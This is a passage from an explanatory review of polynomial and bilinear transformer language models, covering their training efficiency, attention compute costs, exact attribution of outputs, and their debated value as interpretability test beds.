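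In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested how well such models perform. He trained four language models with about 500 million weights on web text, combining two kinds of MLP layer with two kinds of attention, and measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear layers did about as well as SwiGLU, a gated layer used in leading models. Replacing softmax attention slightly increased the training needed, and the polynomial variant needed about 4% more batches of training data overall.

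Riggs's own estimate is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. Bilinear attention added about 10% more weights, which may have helped it, but he started from code that others had carefully tuned for softmax. He suspects that this tuning is why the polynomial variants did much worse in earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small. The models were also not fully polynomial, because they normalised the queries and keys.

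The 4% figure does not include running time. Softmax attention ran much faster in these experiments because it used specialised code for graphics processors, and Riggs assumed equal time per step instead of writing similar code for bilinear attention. He argues from operation counts that bilinear attention could eventually be faster. With n tokens and a head width of d, softmax attention takes about n²d operations because it compares every pair of tokens. Bilinear attention can first add up the earlier tokens' contributions in a table of d³ numbers, which takes about nd³ operations in total.

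According to Riggs, bilinear attention starts to take less compute than softmax attention at about 1,600 tokens for a head width of 128. But with n tokens and a head width of d, bilinear attention's nd³ operations are fewer than softmax attention's n²d only when n exceeds d², which is about 16,000 tokens. At that length, bilinear attention also starts to lose flexibility, because its table of attention scores can have at most d² independent rows, a limit softmax attention doesn't have. Bilinear attention may therefore take less compute on very long texts, but nobody has shown that it works as well as softmax attention on them.

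Experiments with learned activation functions also suggest that attention is harder to replace than the MLP layers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports tests of these functions, including polynomial approximations of them, in language models with up to 12 layers. The learned functions outperformed ReLU and GELU in most cases, but the researchers kept softmax attention because they had found it hard to improve on.

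*Reading Why* (November 2026) tests more directly what polynomials offer, using a small text model with an accuracy of 79.0%. Because the model is a polynomial, its score can be divided exactly among the words of the input. Replacing its bilinear layer with a GELU layer gave a similar accuracy of 77.1%, but the words' contributions no longer added up exactly to the score. The gap between their sum and the score was typically 0.004, but the largest was 6. A version with softmax attention reached 65.7%, though the researchers had not tuned it and don't treat the result as a general judgment of softmax.

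The largest polynomial language models reported so far seem to be those in *Power-Softmax* (2024), with about 1.4 billion weights. Their designers wanted to run models on encrypted data, which is easiest with additions and multiplications alone, rather than to make them easier to interpret. They report performance comparable to the original model, which suggests that polynomials can work at this scale.

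Researchers have trained polynomial language models much larger than any they have analysed as a whole. The model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared at different stages of training had only two attention layers, and Pearce and colleagues analysed each bilinear layer separately.

Depth will probably be the main difficulty. A block that combines bilinear attention (degree 5) with a bilinear layer (degree 2) has degree 10, so 12 blocks have degree 10¹². Layer-by-layer methods avoid writing out all the terms, but nobody has shown that they give useful explanations of a deep language model.

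Proponents argue that polynomial models are worth building even if they never match the best language models. Riggs distinguishes tasks where failure does little harm, such as proposing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, from tasks like driving, where reliability matters more than general ability. Small polynomial models trained for one task might be good enough for tasks like driving, and easier to verify. He hopes this could make reliable, specialised AI more profitable. He doubts that anyone would use polynomial models as leading general models if they turned out to be 50% worse at scale.

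The main objection is that no leading model is known to be built this way. An auditor has to examine the model a company uses and cannot choose its architecture. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that their method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures and that companies would have little incentive to switch if polynomial models performed worse. They argue that such models would still be useful as test beds for interpretability methods.

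Researchers can use polynomial models to test whether a sampling-based method finds a mechanism already known from the weights. They can also use them to learn what to look for in standard models, as they did with induction heads in small attention-only transformers. But a circuit found in a polynomial model is not evidence that a standard model uses the same one, since even models that differ only in their random seed can need different numbers of attention heads for the same task. Training a polynomial model to imitate a standard one would not solve this, because it could learn to produce the same outputs by a different computation, as transcoders can. Researchers would still have to test the circuit by running the standard model.
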